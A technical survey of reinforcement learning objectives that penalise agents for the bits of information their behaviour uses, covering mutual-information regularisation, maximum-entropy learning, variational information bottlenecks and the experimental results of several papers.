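# Reinforcement learning objectives that charge agents for the bits their behaviour uses

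## What it means to charge an agent for bits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn reward. The standard objective counts only reward, so it ranks an agent that reacts to every change in its sensor readings above one that earns slightly less reward while ignoring most of those changes. Some objectives charge the agent for information by subtracting a little reward for each bit that its behaviour uses. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) motivate the idea with a lane-keeping system whose camera delivers millions of bits, although steering depends on only the few that describe how the car is positioned in its lane. They argue that an agent that relies on more information than it needs risks overfitting to the task it trained on.

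### States, actions and returns

In a simple example, a car follows another car along a single-lane road. The state s is the positions and speeds of both cars at one time step. The action a is the pressure on the accelerator or the brake. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the environment returns a next state and a reward r, which here might be the distance covered, less a large penalty for a collision. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and one run from start to finish is an episode. A camera image is an observation and may leave out part of the state, but much of this literature uses "state" and "observation" interchangeably.

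The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum Σₜ γᵗrₜ, where the discount γ is a number just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at each step. Eysenbach and colleagues use this interpretation to justify discounting information at the same rate as reward, since an agent uses no bits after its episode has ended.

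The Q function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Braking lowers the immediate reward because it loses distance, but Q also includes any later benefit of the longer gap. Many learning algorithms estimate Q from experience and shift the policy toward actions with higher estimated values.

### Bits as code lengths

Suppose the lead car holds its speed at half of all time steps, eases off at a quarter, speeds up at an eighth and brakes hard at an eighth. A passenger who has to radio these events in binary could use two digits for each. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, assigned in that order, are shorter on average, at ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the listener can split the stream without separators.

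Each of those lengths is −log₂ of the event's probability, so an event with probability ⅛ takes 3 bits. In general, code lengths and probabilities are interchangeable up to rounding. This follows from the Kraft inequality, a standard result restated in an appendix to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). Shorter codewords for some events force longer ones for others, just as raising one event's probability lowers the probability left for the rest, since the total must be 1. A predictive distribution therefore gives a code length for every outcome without anyone having to build the code.

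The average of −log₂ p under the true probabilities is the entropy, 1.75 bits in this case, and no code can beat it on average. Now let the passenger take the same code to a road where all four events are equally likely. The average message grows to 2.25 bits where 2 would have been enough. The wasted quarter of a bit is the KL divergence from the true distribution p to the distribution q for which the code was built:

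KL(p‖q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], averaging over x drawn from p.

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that does happen, as when the code has no word for hard braking. (With natural logarithms all these quantities come out in nats, of about 1.44 bits each.)

The mutual information between state and action, I(S;A), is how many fewer bits a listener needs to learn the action when they can see the state. Suppose the gap between the cars is short at a quarter of all steps, and the follower brakes exactly then and otherwise holds its speed. A listener who cannot see the road needs 0.81 bits per step to learn what the follower did, while one who can see the gap needs none, so I(S;A) is 0.81 bits per step.

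The same figure, 0.81 bits, can be computed state by state. When the gap is short, the policy always brakes, while the follower's average action distribution gives braking a probability of ¼, so the log ratio is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When the gap is long, the log ratio is log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives 0.81, because mutual information is the average KL divergence from the policy in each state to the average over states. This is the useful form for reinforcement learning because it puts a charge on each step, and the charge is larger for unusual decisions than for routine ones. The log ratio at a single step can be negative if a random policy picks an action that is rarer in that state than it is overall. Tishby and Polani point out in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* that only the average is guaranteed to be nonnegative.

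Ratios also work better for continuous actions. An exact pedal position is a real number, and describing it in full would take infinitely many bits. The precision cancels in a ratio of two densities, so objectives for continuous control charge the agent for log ratios instead of raw code lengths.

### An upper bound the agent can compute

In most of these agents, an encoder network turns a camera image x into a random representation z, and the policy uses z to choose an action. To charge for I(X;Z), the designer needs two densities, p(z|x) and the marginal p(z). The encoder supplies p(z|x), but p(z) is intractable because it requires averaging p(z|x) over every image the car might meet under its current policy, and it changes whenever the policy does.

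Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give the usual way round this, which they trace to Barber and Agakov in 2003. Pick any distribution m(z) that is easy to evaluate, then multiply and divide by it inside the logarithm:

I(X;Z) = E[log p(z|x) − log p(z)]

= E[log p(z|x) − log m(z)] − E[log p(z) − log m(z)]

= E[log p(z|x) − log m(z)] − KL(p(z)‖m(z)).

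The last term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Dropping it can only raise the total, which leaves an upper bound that can be computed. For the follower's pedals, replacing the true action frequencies of ¼ and ¾ with a prior of ½ and ½ gives exactly 1 bit per step. The true figure is 0.81 bits, and the excess of 0.19 is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

The distribution m is the prior over representations. The bound is never lower than the amount of information the agent actually uses, so keeping the bound within a limit keeps the information within it too. But a badly chosen prior also raises the bound, so training pushes the agent's representations toward the shape of m whether or not that shape suits the task. Training m along with the encoder narrows the gap between the bound and the true amount of information. Robust predictable control goes further by using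 a latent dynamics model to predict a new m at each step from the previous representation and action.

### A price or a budget

Write cₜ for the information cost at step t. The common template is then to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ)],

where λ is the price per bit. A bit is worth buying if it adds more than λ to the return, and at λ = 0 the objective is ordinary reinforcement learning. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, provide a recent instance: they subtract λ(log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log p(aₜ)) from each reward, where p is a running average of the agent's own actions.

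Economists studied a version of this earlier. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, put a hard cap on bits by letting decision makers' actions depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. The cap produces sluggish responses like those economists usually attribute to adjustment costs. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, present the version that charges for bits instead. In their example, a manager who sets a price can study market conditions as closely as she likes, at a cost of λ times the mutual information between conditions and decision. For a single decision, the optimal probability of action y in state x is proportional to p(y)·exp(U(y,x)/λ), where U is the utility and p(y) is how often the manager chooses y overall. With information in nats, a utility advantage of λ multiplies an action's usual odds by about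 2.7. The manager therefore stays close to her habits when λ is large and picks the best action almost every time when λ is near zero.

In reinforcement learning, the capped form maximises E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ C. The two forms are connected because λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. C is easier to reuse across tasks because λ is measured in reward per bit, so if every reward is multiplied by ten, the same λ penalises information only a tenth as much relative to reward. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore fix C and let the algorithm find λ, which starts at one millionth, rises whenever the measured information use exceeds C, and falls when it is below C.

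The paper introduces C as bits per episode, but its algorithm compares C with the average number of bits used per transition, and its results are in bits per observation. At 0.3 bits per observation, an episode of a thousand steps uses 300 bits. Notation for the multiplier also varies between papers. Tishby and Polani attach β to the reward, so it corresponds to 1/λ, while Wu and Sims use β for λ itself. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, writes out both the form that caps bits and the form that penalises them, with separate limits for information about states and information about actions.

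### Charging in the reward or only in the loss

A supervised learner is given its data and can save bits only by encoding that data more compactly. An agent can also change which situations it encounters, but it will do so to save bits only if its Q function includes the charge.

Suppose the following car earns a reward of 1.00 per step when it tailgates and needs 2 bits per step to track the lead car. If it hangs back, it earns 0.90 and needs 0.2 bits. At λ = 0.1, the net rewards are 0.80 for tailgating and 0.88 for hanging back. When the charge is part of the reward, the Q function adds up these net rewards, so easing off gets credit for all the bits it will save later, and the car drops back.

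Now suppose the designer adds λc to the encoder's training loss and trains the Q function on plain reward. This trains the encoder to send fewer bits about each image in the data. The Q values leave out λc, so they are still 1.00 and 0.90, and the car goes on tailgating while it tracks the lead car less precisely. If the lost precision leads to collisions, the Q values will reflect them.

van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, had already asked how local decisions can lighten the load of sensory information that an agent must process later. In the driving simulations of Eysenbach and colleagues, cars under a tight budget did leave longer gaps.

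A charge in the reward can also have unintended effects. If λ is high enough to make the net reward negative, an agent that can end its episode gains by doing so. After their agent often hit other cars in one driving task, Eysenbach and colleagues added a penalty of 50 for crashes. They do not say what caused the crashes, and a reward for speed could explain them just as well as the charge could.

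### What can carry a price

The template leaves open what cₜ counts. The main candidates are these:

- The bits that the policy reads from its observations, log p(z|x) − log m(z). They average zero if the representation follows m whatever the camera shows.
- Departures from a default policy π₀, log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s). Driving as the default drives is free, however closely the default itself watches the road.
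- The agent's action sequence, charged at its code length under some model of such sequences.
- The state sequence, charged in the same way, so that erratic traffic adds to the bill along with erratic driving.
- The length of the default policy's own description.

These charges can differ widely for the same behaviour. A driver who ignores the road and presses the pedals at random uses no information from the observations, but the sequence of presses has no short description. A driver who keeps repeating three steps of acceleration and one of braking produces a sequence with a very short description, but is charged at almost every step for departing from the default if the default is to hold a steady speed.

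Regular sequences have short descriptions. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third has about four 0s for every 1 but is otherwise random, so it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits. The entropy rate is the average number of bits per step given everything that came before. It is 0 for the first string, 1 for the second and about 0.72 for the third.

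Tishby and Polani applied this idea to sequences of decisions in 2011. They treat each junction of a maze as a roundabout, where the only choice at every exit is to leave or carry on. A route is then a string of binary digits, and the length of the shortest string that leads from one place to another measures the trip's complexity. Their general measure, information-to-go, covers the whole future of a run. Each step adds the surprise of the next state relative to a fixed prior and the departure of the next action from the average action, so the charge covers what the environment does as well as what the agent decides. They tested it on a small maze with a penalty of 1 per step. When the charge per bit was high, the agent wandered almost at random and took a long time to arrive. Routes shortened as the charge fell, and as it approached zero, the method picked a policy that needed the least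 information among those with the best possible reward.

If the default policy is free to learn, it can copy the agent's policy, and the charge for departures falls to zero however intricate the behaviour is. Charging for the default policy's own length prevents this. The minimum description length principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978, addresses the same problem in statistics by choosing the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data with its help. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) applies this principle by treating the agent's policy as the data and the default policy as the hypothesis. Both policies are recurrent neural networks with the same design and inputs, so the default stays simpler only because the objective favours a compressed one. The weakness of this approach is that L(H) depends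 on the choice of code. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, and this is equally true of a default policy, whose code the designer picks.

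## Charging for how much actions depend on the state

One of the simplest charges needs no model of the world. It compares the agent's action distribution in the current state with its average over all the states it meets, and prices the difference. A car that brakes at a random quarter of all steps pays nothing on average. One that brakes exactly when the gap is short, as in the earlier example, pays 0.81 bits per step. Only information that shows up in the actions counts, so an agent with four actions can never average more than 2 bits per step, however many pixels it looked at on the way. (Pricing the output of an encoder can catch more than that.)

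### The best policy at a given price

Let π₀(a) be any default policy that ignores the state, and let p(a) be the agent's own average action distribution. The expected log ratio between policy and default splits in two, just as the bound on I(X;Z) did:

E[log π(a|s) − log π₀(a)] = I(S;A) + KL(p‖π₀).

The last term is zero only when π₀ equals p, so the default that minimises the penalty is the agent's own average action distribution. An agent that can choose its default as well as its policy is therefore penalised by λ times the mutual information between state and action.

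Now hold the default fixed and look at a single state. The agent wants the π that maximises

Σₐ π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − λ log(π(a|s)/π₀(a))].

Define a candidate policy π\*(a|s) = π₀(a)·exp(Q(s,a)/λ)/Z(s), where Z(s) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for Q and substituting it into the objective leaves

λ log Z(s) − λ KL(π(·|s)‖π\*(·|s)).

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π = π\*. So the best policy is the default reweighted by exp(Q/λ), the same form that economists found for the inattentive manager. (With λ per nat the weights are powers of e, and with λ per bit they are powers of 2.)

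The policy formula uses the average, which itself depends on the policy. The standard remedy is to compute the policy from the current average, recompute the average from that policy, and repeat. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) applies these two steps to a one-step problem and traces them to work by Blahut and by Arimoto in 1972. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, proved that the alternation converges when the state distribution and the estimates of future value stay fixed. If it starts from a uniform policy over four actions, their bound limits the average shortfall over M rounds to 2λ/M. The starting policy must give every action some probability, because an action whose average probability is zero stays at zero in every later round.

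### Two states and two actions

Suppose two states are equally likely and the agent earns 1 for the action that matches the state. By symmetry its average is half and half, so with λ per bit it matches with probability

2^(1/λ)/(2^(1/λ) + 1) = 1/(1 + 2^(−1/λ)).

At λ = 1, the agent matches with probability 2/3 and uses 0.08 bits per decision. At λ = 0.5, it matches with probability 0.8 and uses 0.28 bits, for a net reward of 0.66. Matching every time would use a full bit, which at λ = 0.5 leaves a net reward of 0.5, the same as guessing.

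No penalty makes this agent ignore the state completely. Even at λ = 10, it picks the right action 51.7% of the time, because favouring that action slightly uses less than a thousandth of a bit.

That changes if one of the states occurs 90% of the time. Always taking the action that suits the common state now earns 0.9 on average and uses no bits. This policy is best if the other action's average probability, starting from a tiny value ε, shrinks towards zero under repeated updates. One round of updates multiplies ε by about 0.9/x + 0.1x, where x = 2^(1/λ). This factor is below 1 when x is between 1 and 9, so the probability shrinks whenever λ exceeds 1/log₂9, or about 0.32. At λ = 1, for example, the average probability of the action that suits the common state rises from 0.50 to 0.63, 0.74 and 0.83 in the first three rounds, and continues towards 1.

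Below the threshold, the agent reacts to the rare state, but not reliably. At λ = 0.25 it takes the right action there only 44% of the time, against 99.7% in the common state, although a match is worth the same in both. This happens because the reweighting starts from the average action distribution, which gives the rare action a probability below 5%. The effect matters for any task where unusual situations are important.

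### A uniform default gives maximum-entropy learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward for the policy's entropy. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control, is an example. This objective follows from the charge above when π₀ is uniform over the |A| available actions. The log ratio is then log π(a|s) + log|A|, which averages to log|A| minus the policy's entropy. Charging for departures from uniform at rate λ is therefore equivalent to rewarding entropy at rate λ, up to a constant of λ log|A| per step. This constant matters only if episodes can differ in length. If the agent can end an episode early, the entropy bonus makes continuing slightly more attractive, while the charge makes it slightly less so.

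A uniform default penalises the agent for more than its use of the state. By the identity above, the penalty is I(S;A) plus the divergence of the agent's average action distribution from uniform, so an agent that always takes the same one of two actions is charged a full bit per step even though it ignores the state. In the 90/10 example at λ = 1, the maximum-entropy agent matches the state two times in three, whichever state it is in, and earns 0.67, while the agent with the learned average earns 0.9. As λ grows, the maximum-entropy agent drifts towards choosing at random, while the agent with the learned average stays with the best single action. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* finds the same zero-information limit, and Leibfried and Grau-Moya show the contrast in a grid world.

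The uniform default does have one real advantage, which is that it never moves.

### When the policy decides which states it visits

In a sequential task, Q must include future charges. With a fixed default π₀, the value of a state is λ log Σₐ π₀(a)exp(Q(s,a)/λ), a softened maximum over actions, and a learning algorithm can update each state separately. This no longer works when the default is the agent's own average policy, because that average weights the policy in each state by how often the agent visits it, and the visits also depend on the policy.

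The follower from the earlier example brakes at a quarter of all steps, so it is charged 2 bits each time it brakes. If it learns to leave a longer gap and brakes at only one step in sixteen, the charge for braking at a short gap rises to 4 bits. The net reward for the same action in the same state then drops by 2λ, even though nothing about the road has changed. The car is still better off overall, because its average charge falls from 0.81 to 0.34 bits per step, but its learning algorithm has to estimate Q for a reward that changes as the policy improves.

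Tishby and Polani avoided the problem by averaging over a uniform distribution of states, and left matching that distribution to the states the agent actually visits for later work. In their theory, Leibfried and Grau-Moya also assume a state distribution that does not depend on the policy. Even with this assumption, their convergence proof covers only a single update of the value function. The standard arguments that repeated updates reach a unique answer do not apply directly, because the average makes the updates for different states depend on one another. The full procedure did converge in grid worlds.

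### From mazes to Atari and simulated robots

Rubin, Shamir and Tishby addressed the trade-off in 2012 with InfoRL, a method that penalizes "control information", the bits needed to turn a default policy into the chosen one. Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023), in *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, illustrate it with a policy of always heading north. This policy requires no control information if the default also heads north, more if the default picks directions at random, and most if the default systematically heads elsewhere. Varying the weight of the penalty traces out a frontier, the highest reward attainable for each amount of control information. In the 2023 study, the default was a route that participants had practised in a virtual maze, so unlike p(a) it varied with position.

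Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, brought the learned average to deep reinforcement learning. Their agent keeps a running estimate of this average, moves it slightly at each step towards the policy in the current state, and uses it to compute values and pick exploratory actions. They tested the agent on 19 Atari games against a deep Q-network, which has no charge, and soft Q-learning, which has a uniform default. They scaled scores so that a random player gets 0 and a human 100. After 50 million steps, the agent's median score was about 30% above soft Q-learning's and 50% above the Q-network's. It had the best score in 11 games, against five for soft Q-learning and three for the Q-network. The means over each agent's best snapshots were closer, at 413 for their agent, 389 for soft Q-learning and 356 for the Q-network.

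Better exploration explains little of this. On eight of the games, Grau-Moya and colleagues let soft Q-learning explore with the learned average too, and it improved only slightly. However, the charge per bit changed during training. In Atari it shrank as the Q-network's prediction error did, and in the grid worlds it fell on a fixed schedule meant to end near ordinary Q-learning. The results are thus good evidence that the charge helps an agent learn, but not that an agent does well while the charge per bit stays high.

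According to the paper, the method could fail if an action is useful only once and usually brings a penalty, because the action's average probability may drop so low that the agent never tries it again. This did not happen in an 8×8 grid where the agent had to go left exactly once, and the agent performed about as well as the baselines. The paper suggests mixing some uniform exploration back in as a precaution.

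MIRACLE, the algorithm in Leibfried and Grau-Moya's paper, extends the charge to continuous actions. A histogram of past actions doesn't work for these, so a second network learns to turn random noise into actions like those in the agent's stored experience, and MIRACLE estimates p(a) by averaging over noise samples. It also uses the stored experience in place of the state distribution, since most arbitrary combinations of joint angles and speeds would be impossible for the robot. The MIRACLE and SAC implementations differ only in the default, so comparing them isolates its effect. Over ten seeds, MIRACLE consistently beat SAC on simulated robots with few joints. Results on more complex robots were mixed, though MIRACLE clearly won on the four-legged Ant. Leibfried and Grau-Moya attribute the failures to the pull towards past actions, which are not always worth repeating.

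Later results were less favourable to MIRACLE. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) compared it with SAC on eight tasks from another robotics benchmark, with five seeds each, and SAC generally did better when observations were noise-free. The paper also tested both algorithms in a small grid where the shortest path alternates between up and right. SAC took several different paths, while MIRACLE went straight up and then straight right. A charge on single actions does not favour regular alternation, whereas a prior over action sequences would.

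### MI-SARSA and the time a decision takes

The most recent algorithm in this line is meant as a model of human and animal learning. Wu and Sims add the charge to SARSA, an old method named after the five things it uses in each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. After each action, their MI-SARSA updates its running average p and subtracts the charge for departing from p, which leaves a net reward r̂ₜ. It then draws the next action and updates

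Q(sₜ,aₜ) ← Q(sₜ,aₜ) + α[r̂ₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)],

where α is the learning rate. The policy is a plain softmax, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ) for a fixed temperature τ.

This looks different from the optimum derived above, since p does not appear in the softmax. It gets in through Q, which here includes the charge for the current action. For a single decision, if learning settles, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ(log π(a|s) − log p(a)), and combining this with the softmax gives

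π(a|s) ∝ p(a)^(λ/(λ+τ))·exp(r(s,a)/(λ+τ)).

As τ approaches zero, this becomes the earlier reweighted average. At higher temperatures, it is the best policy for an objective that subtracts λ per nat of mutual information and adds τ per nat of entropy, so MI-SARSA combines the two kinds of default.

Wu and Sims tested it on two small grids. In their 8×8 version of Frozen Lake, the agent gets 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 for falling into a hole and 1 for every step. In Cliff Walking, a 4×12 grid, it loses 1 for every step and 100 for stepping off the cliff. They varied λ from 0 to 5, trained each agent for 1,000 episodes, and averaged over 50 random seeds. In both tasks, return rose with the amount of information the policy used. The charge's effect on consistency is less clear. Wu and Sims write that low-information policies varied more from seed to seed, but in their caption for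 the Cliff Walking results they report larger variance at high information.

What sets the paper apart is its prediction about reaction times. Wu and Sims start from experiments by Hick in 1952, in which people took longer to respond in proportion to the information needed to settle on a response. They propose that the time to act in state s is

RT(s) = RT₀ + m·KL(π(·|s)‖p),

a fixed delay plus an amount proportional to how far the policy in that state departs from habit. Without a charge, predicted times were long and varied a good deal across the grid. With a higher λ, most states fell back to the fixed delay, while decisions stayed slow beside the holes, near the goal and along the narrow path above the cliff.

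Wu and Sims calculated these times from the formula using arbitrarily chosen constants, and have not fitted the model to human data. The maze study offers some indirect support, since Lancia and colleagues found that people deliberated more where information about the goal was more valuable. But the default in that study was a practised route, so the finding does not test whether people slow down when they depart from their average action.

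Wu and Sims also tested agents in changing environments. Each agent trained on 20 versions of a task for 100 episodes each, with holes in new places in Frozen Lake or three deadly monsters added to Cliff Walking. They measured the change in return at each switch as the average over the first 20 episodes of the new version minus the average over the last 20 of the old one. Return dropped most for agents with little or no charge. The drop shrank as λ rose, and at high λ it became a gain. Wu and Sims warn against reading this as successful transfer, since heavily charged agents learn so slowly that they may still be improving when the task changes. The return at the end of each 100-episode block fell steadily as λ increased.

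A smaller drop is partly to be expected from an agent that earned less before the switch. If one agent falls from −20 to −60 at a switch and another from −70 to −75, the second has the smaller drop but is worse off throughout. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show whether a charged agent earns more than an uncharged one just after a switch, which is what robustness would mean in practice. The agents also observe only their own position on the grid, so they cannot discover that a hole has moved without falling into it, however closely they attend to the state.

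## Information bottlenecks between observation and action

A penalty on the information in an agent's actions misses anything the agent encodes but does not act on. To include that information, a designer can put a noisy channel between observation and action and penalize the bits that pass through it. Designers usually use the variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues developed in 2016 for supervised learning.

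### From image to action

At each time step, the encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate i of the representation z. The agent draws noise εᵢ from a standard Gaussian and sets zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ. A second network, the action head, takes only z as input and outputs a distribution over actions. Keeping the noise separate from μ and σ lets gradients reach the encoder even though z is random.

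The prior over representations is also a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, and it never changes. The charge is the KL divergence between the encoder's output and this prior, which has a simple formula:

KL(p(z|x)‖N(0,I)) = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²) nats.

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image incurs no penalty and contains only noise. The penalty grows when the agent moves a mean away from zero or shrinks the noise around it.

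Suppose the following car's action depends only on whether the gap is short, which is true half the time. Its encoder could signal this in one coordinate with a mean of +1 or −1 and σ = 0.1. This signal is very reliable, but it incurs a penalty of 3.3 bits per observation to convey 1 bit of information. With means of ±0.9 and σ = 0.44, the penalty falls to 1.2 bits, and an action head that uses only the sign of z is wrong about 2% of the time.

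The charge also limits how much the action can depend on the image. Expand the information that z and the action A jointly carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;A|Z) = I(X;A) + I(X;Z|A).

The second term on the left is zero because the image affects the action only through z. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Hence I(X;A) ≤ I(X;Z), which is the data-processing inequality. The average charge is an upper bound on I(X;Z), so if it is 0.5 bits per observation, the agent's actions carry at most 0.5 bits of information about the image.

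The bottleneck limits the information the action head gets about the image only if all of it passes through z and the noise is on. Without noise, z can carry any amount of information.

### Where the charge goes and when the noise acts

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) penalised information use only in the training loss, so their agent, IBAC, gains nothing by seeking situations that need fewer bits. They compressed the agent's observations because early in training it has seen only a few states near its starting point and can easily come to rely on features that do not generalise.

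In reinforcement learning, a noisy representation can trigger a bad action that ends the episode, and it makes value estimates and gradients more variable. Igl and colleagues address this with selective noise injection, which sets z to its mean when the agent gathers experience or estimates values. The policy update then mixes gradients computed with and without noise. This works better in practice, but the agent acts using the noiseless policy, so the data-processing bound no longer applies to its behaviour.

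IBAC was tested in Multiroom, a grid world that generates a new layout of one to three rooms for every episode. With selective noise, it solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. The other agents solved under 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts. These results are evidence of better learning, but we can infer little from them about a gap between training and test performance, because the training and test layouts came from the same unlimited supply.

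Igl and colleagues measured the gap between training and test performance on Coinrun, a platform game, by training agents on 500 levels and then testing them on new ones. The baseline already used weight decay and distorted training images. It performed worse on the new levels with dropout or batch normalisation added, and clearly better with IBAC and selective noise, over three seeds. But when they removed weight decay and image distortion, IBAC learned quickly and then its test score declined with further training. They conclude that the bottleneck does not prevent overfitting by itself.

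Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the information penalty to both the loss and the reward. Their formula for the modified reward has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward the agent for using bits, but their objective subtracts the penalty, so the plus is probably a slip. They also found that a large penalty at the start of training swamps the learning signal, so they begin with a noiseless encoder and the penalty's weight λ at 0. They then raise λ gradually, so that the agent first learns the task and then learns which information it can do without.

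Rosas proposes the opposite order for small problems with a finite set of states. His agent starts with a coarse description of states and actions, and refines it once the error from incomplete learning falls below the error from the coarseness. Rosas wants to avoid learning detail before it is useful, whereas Lu and colleagues want to keep a policy working while its input gets noisier.

In Lu and colleagues' maze experiment, an agent trained on three mazes and then continued training on a fourth. With a tight bottleneck it reached a near-optimal reward about twice as fast as an agent without one. A very loose bottleneck made almost no difference. Their other tests involved no retraining:

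- In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, training used pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and push forces from 7 to 13. The bottleneck agent scored above 195 out of 200 in all six extreme tests, with poles up to 6.8 long and forces of 80 and 160.
- In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training covered torso densities from 750 to 1,000 and testing covered 50 to 2,000. The bottleneck helped most at low densities. Both agents did worse outside the training range.
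- In Humanoid, with altered body mass and joint damping, the average reward on unseen settings was about 30% higher than the baseline's.

It is not clear that compression explains the striking CartPole result. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed, but not the pole's length, so the encoder had little information about the training configurations to leave out. At the chosen λ of 0.00005 per nat, even 100 nats per step would reduce the reward by only half a percent, so the penalty can hardly have changed which states the agent preferred. Training with noise may have made the policy less sensitive to small differences, which would also help with unfamiliar poles. Lu and colleagues also appear to have chosen λ by its performance on the unseen configurations, and generalisation collapsed when λ rose much further, so the reported gains are probably somewhat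 high.

### Charging for the state or for a look

Much of what an image contains is irrelevant to the task. In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) penalize the information the representation carries about the underlying state, such as the position and speed of a ball, instead of the information it carries about the image. Their encoder also receives its own previous output, which gives the robot memory.

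They do not use a fixed Gaussian prior. They train a separate network at each time step to tell matched pairs of state and representation from shuffled ones, and they estimate the mutual information between state and representation from how well the network does this. This avoids the overestimate in the earlier example, but the new estimate tends to be too low. Their robustness theorem bounds the cost in a changed environment by a risk term plus the mutual information, so a low estimate could make the bound look tighter than it is. They acknowledge this and rely on experiments instead.

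The baseline was an ordinary policy gradient agent with the same networks. In the first task, a robot on a line between a wall and a lava pit had to stop at a target. The ordinary agent drove straight to the target. The agent charged for information first drove into the wall, which established its position without any sensing, and then moved back a set distance, a strategy close to open-loop control. Its average cost in training was slightly higher, at 36 against 31, but under the heaviest sensor noise its cost was 37 while the ordinary agent's rose to 172.

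A task that involved catching a ball using camera images showed a similar tradeoff. In training, the agent with the bottleneck missed by 18 cm and the ordinary agent by 9 cm. With heavy pixel noise, they missed by 27 cm and 1.87 m respectively. The agent with the bottleneck also did better on six of seven new wall textures, though it failed badly on two of them. When a robot arm had to grasp a mug, turning the mug to unfamiliar angles raised the failure rate from 9% to 13% for the agent with the bottleneck and from 11% to 18% for the ordinary one. When the mug was moved to unfamiliar positions, both failed about equally often, at rates near 36%, because grasping the mug requires information about its position, which a bottleneck cannot discard.

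These encoders all process the whole observation before compressing it, so they don't reduce sensing or computation. Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, add that an encoder trained to compress familiar inputs may fail to compress new ones. Their agent sees a standard input s without charge. A small network then uses s alone to compute the probability of reading an additional input g, such as the direction of a goal, a message or the output of a planner. If the agent does not read g, it draws z from the prior, so z contains no information about g. The charge limits how much the action depends on g once s is known.

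Goyal and colleagues trained agents in mazes of two small rooms and tested them in larger ones. Their agent reached the goal in 82% of six-room mazes and 60% of twelve-room mazes. InfoBot, an earlier bottleneck agent that always reads the goal, reached it in 72% and 55%, and an agent with unrestricted access to the goal in 66% and 49%. The most informative baseline could choose to look at the goal as one of its actions, for a small fixed penalty. It succeeded in only 57% and 43%, so an explicit penalty for looking was not enough to produce the gain. On a second set of mazes, where the agent had to find an object, the new method had a larger lead, with 52% against 24% for the next best method in the largest rooms.

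The agent also accessed the extra input at sensible moments. When that input came from a compute-heavy planner, 72% of the accesses happened near junctions. In a task where ten agents had to coordinate, the agent read the others' messages 34% of the time and finished slightly closer to its targets than agents that always read them.

The bit counts are less exact than these results suggest. The derivation assumes that s and g are independent, which is false in most mazes because the view ahead carries information about where the goal can be. A noiseless reading of a continuous goal also has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian. The paper uses a finite formula in place of that divergence, so its bit counts are better for comparing agents than as absolute amounts.

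### Storing less about the training tasks

Most of this work rests on the argument that a policy that uses little information from each observation has fewer ways to recognise the particular tasks it trained on, so it should lose less performance when the tasks change. Theorems from supervised learning support a version of this. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adapts them to robots that learn by copying demonstrations. Its bound on the generalisation error grows with the information z retains about the observation beyond what the action needs, I(X;Z|A), and with how much the trained encoder depends on the particular training data.

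The bottleneck penalises the information the encoder passes on about each image, but not the information it has stored about the training data. An encoder that had memorised all 500 Coinrun levels and output only "jump" or "don't jump" would still pass at most one bit per image. This would explain how IBAC could overfit despite its penalty. Some bounds avoid the problem by assuming that the encoder is independent of the training data, an assumption that *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) calls too strong.

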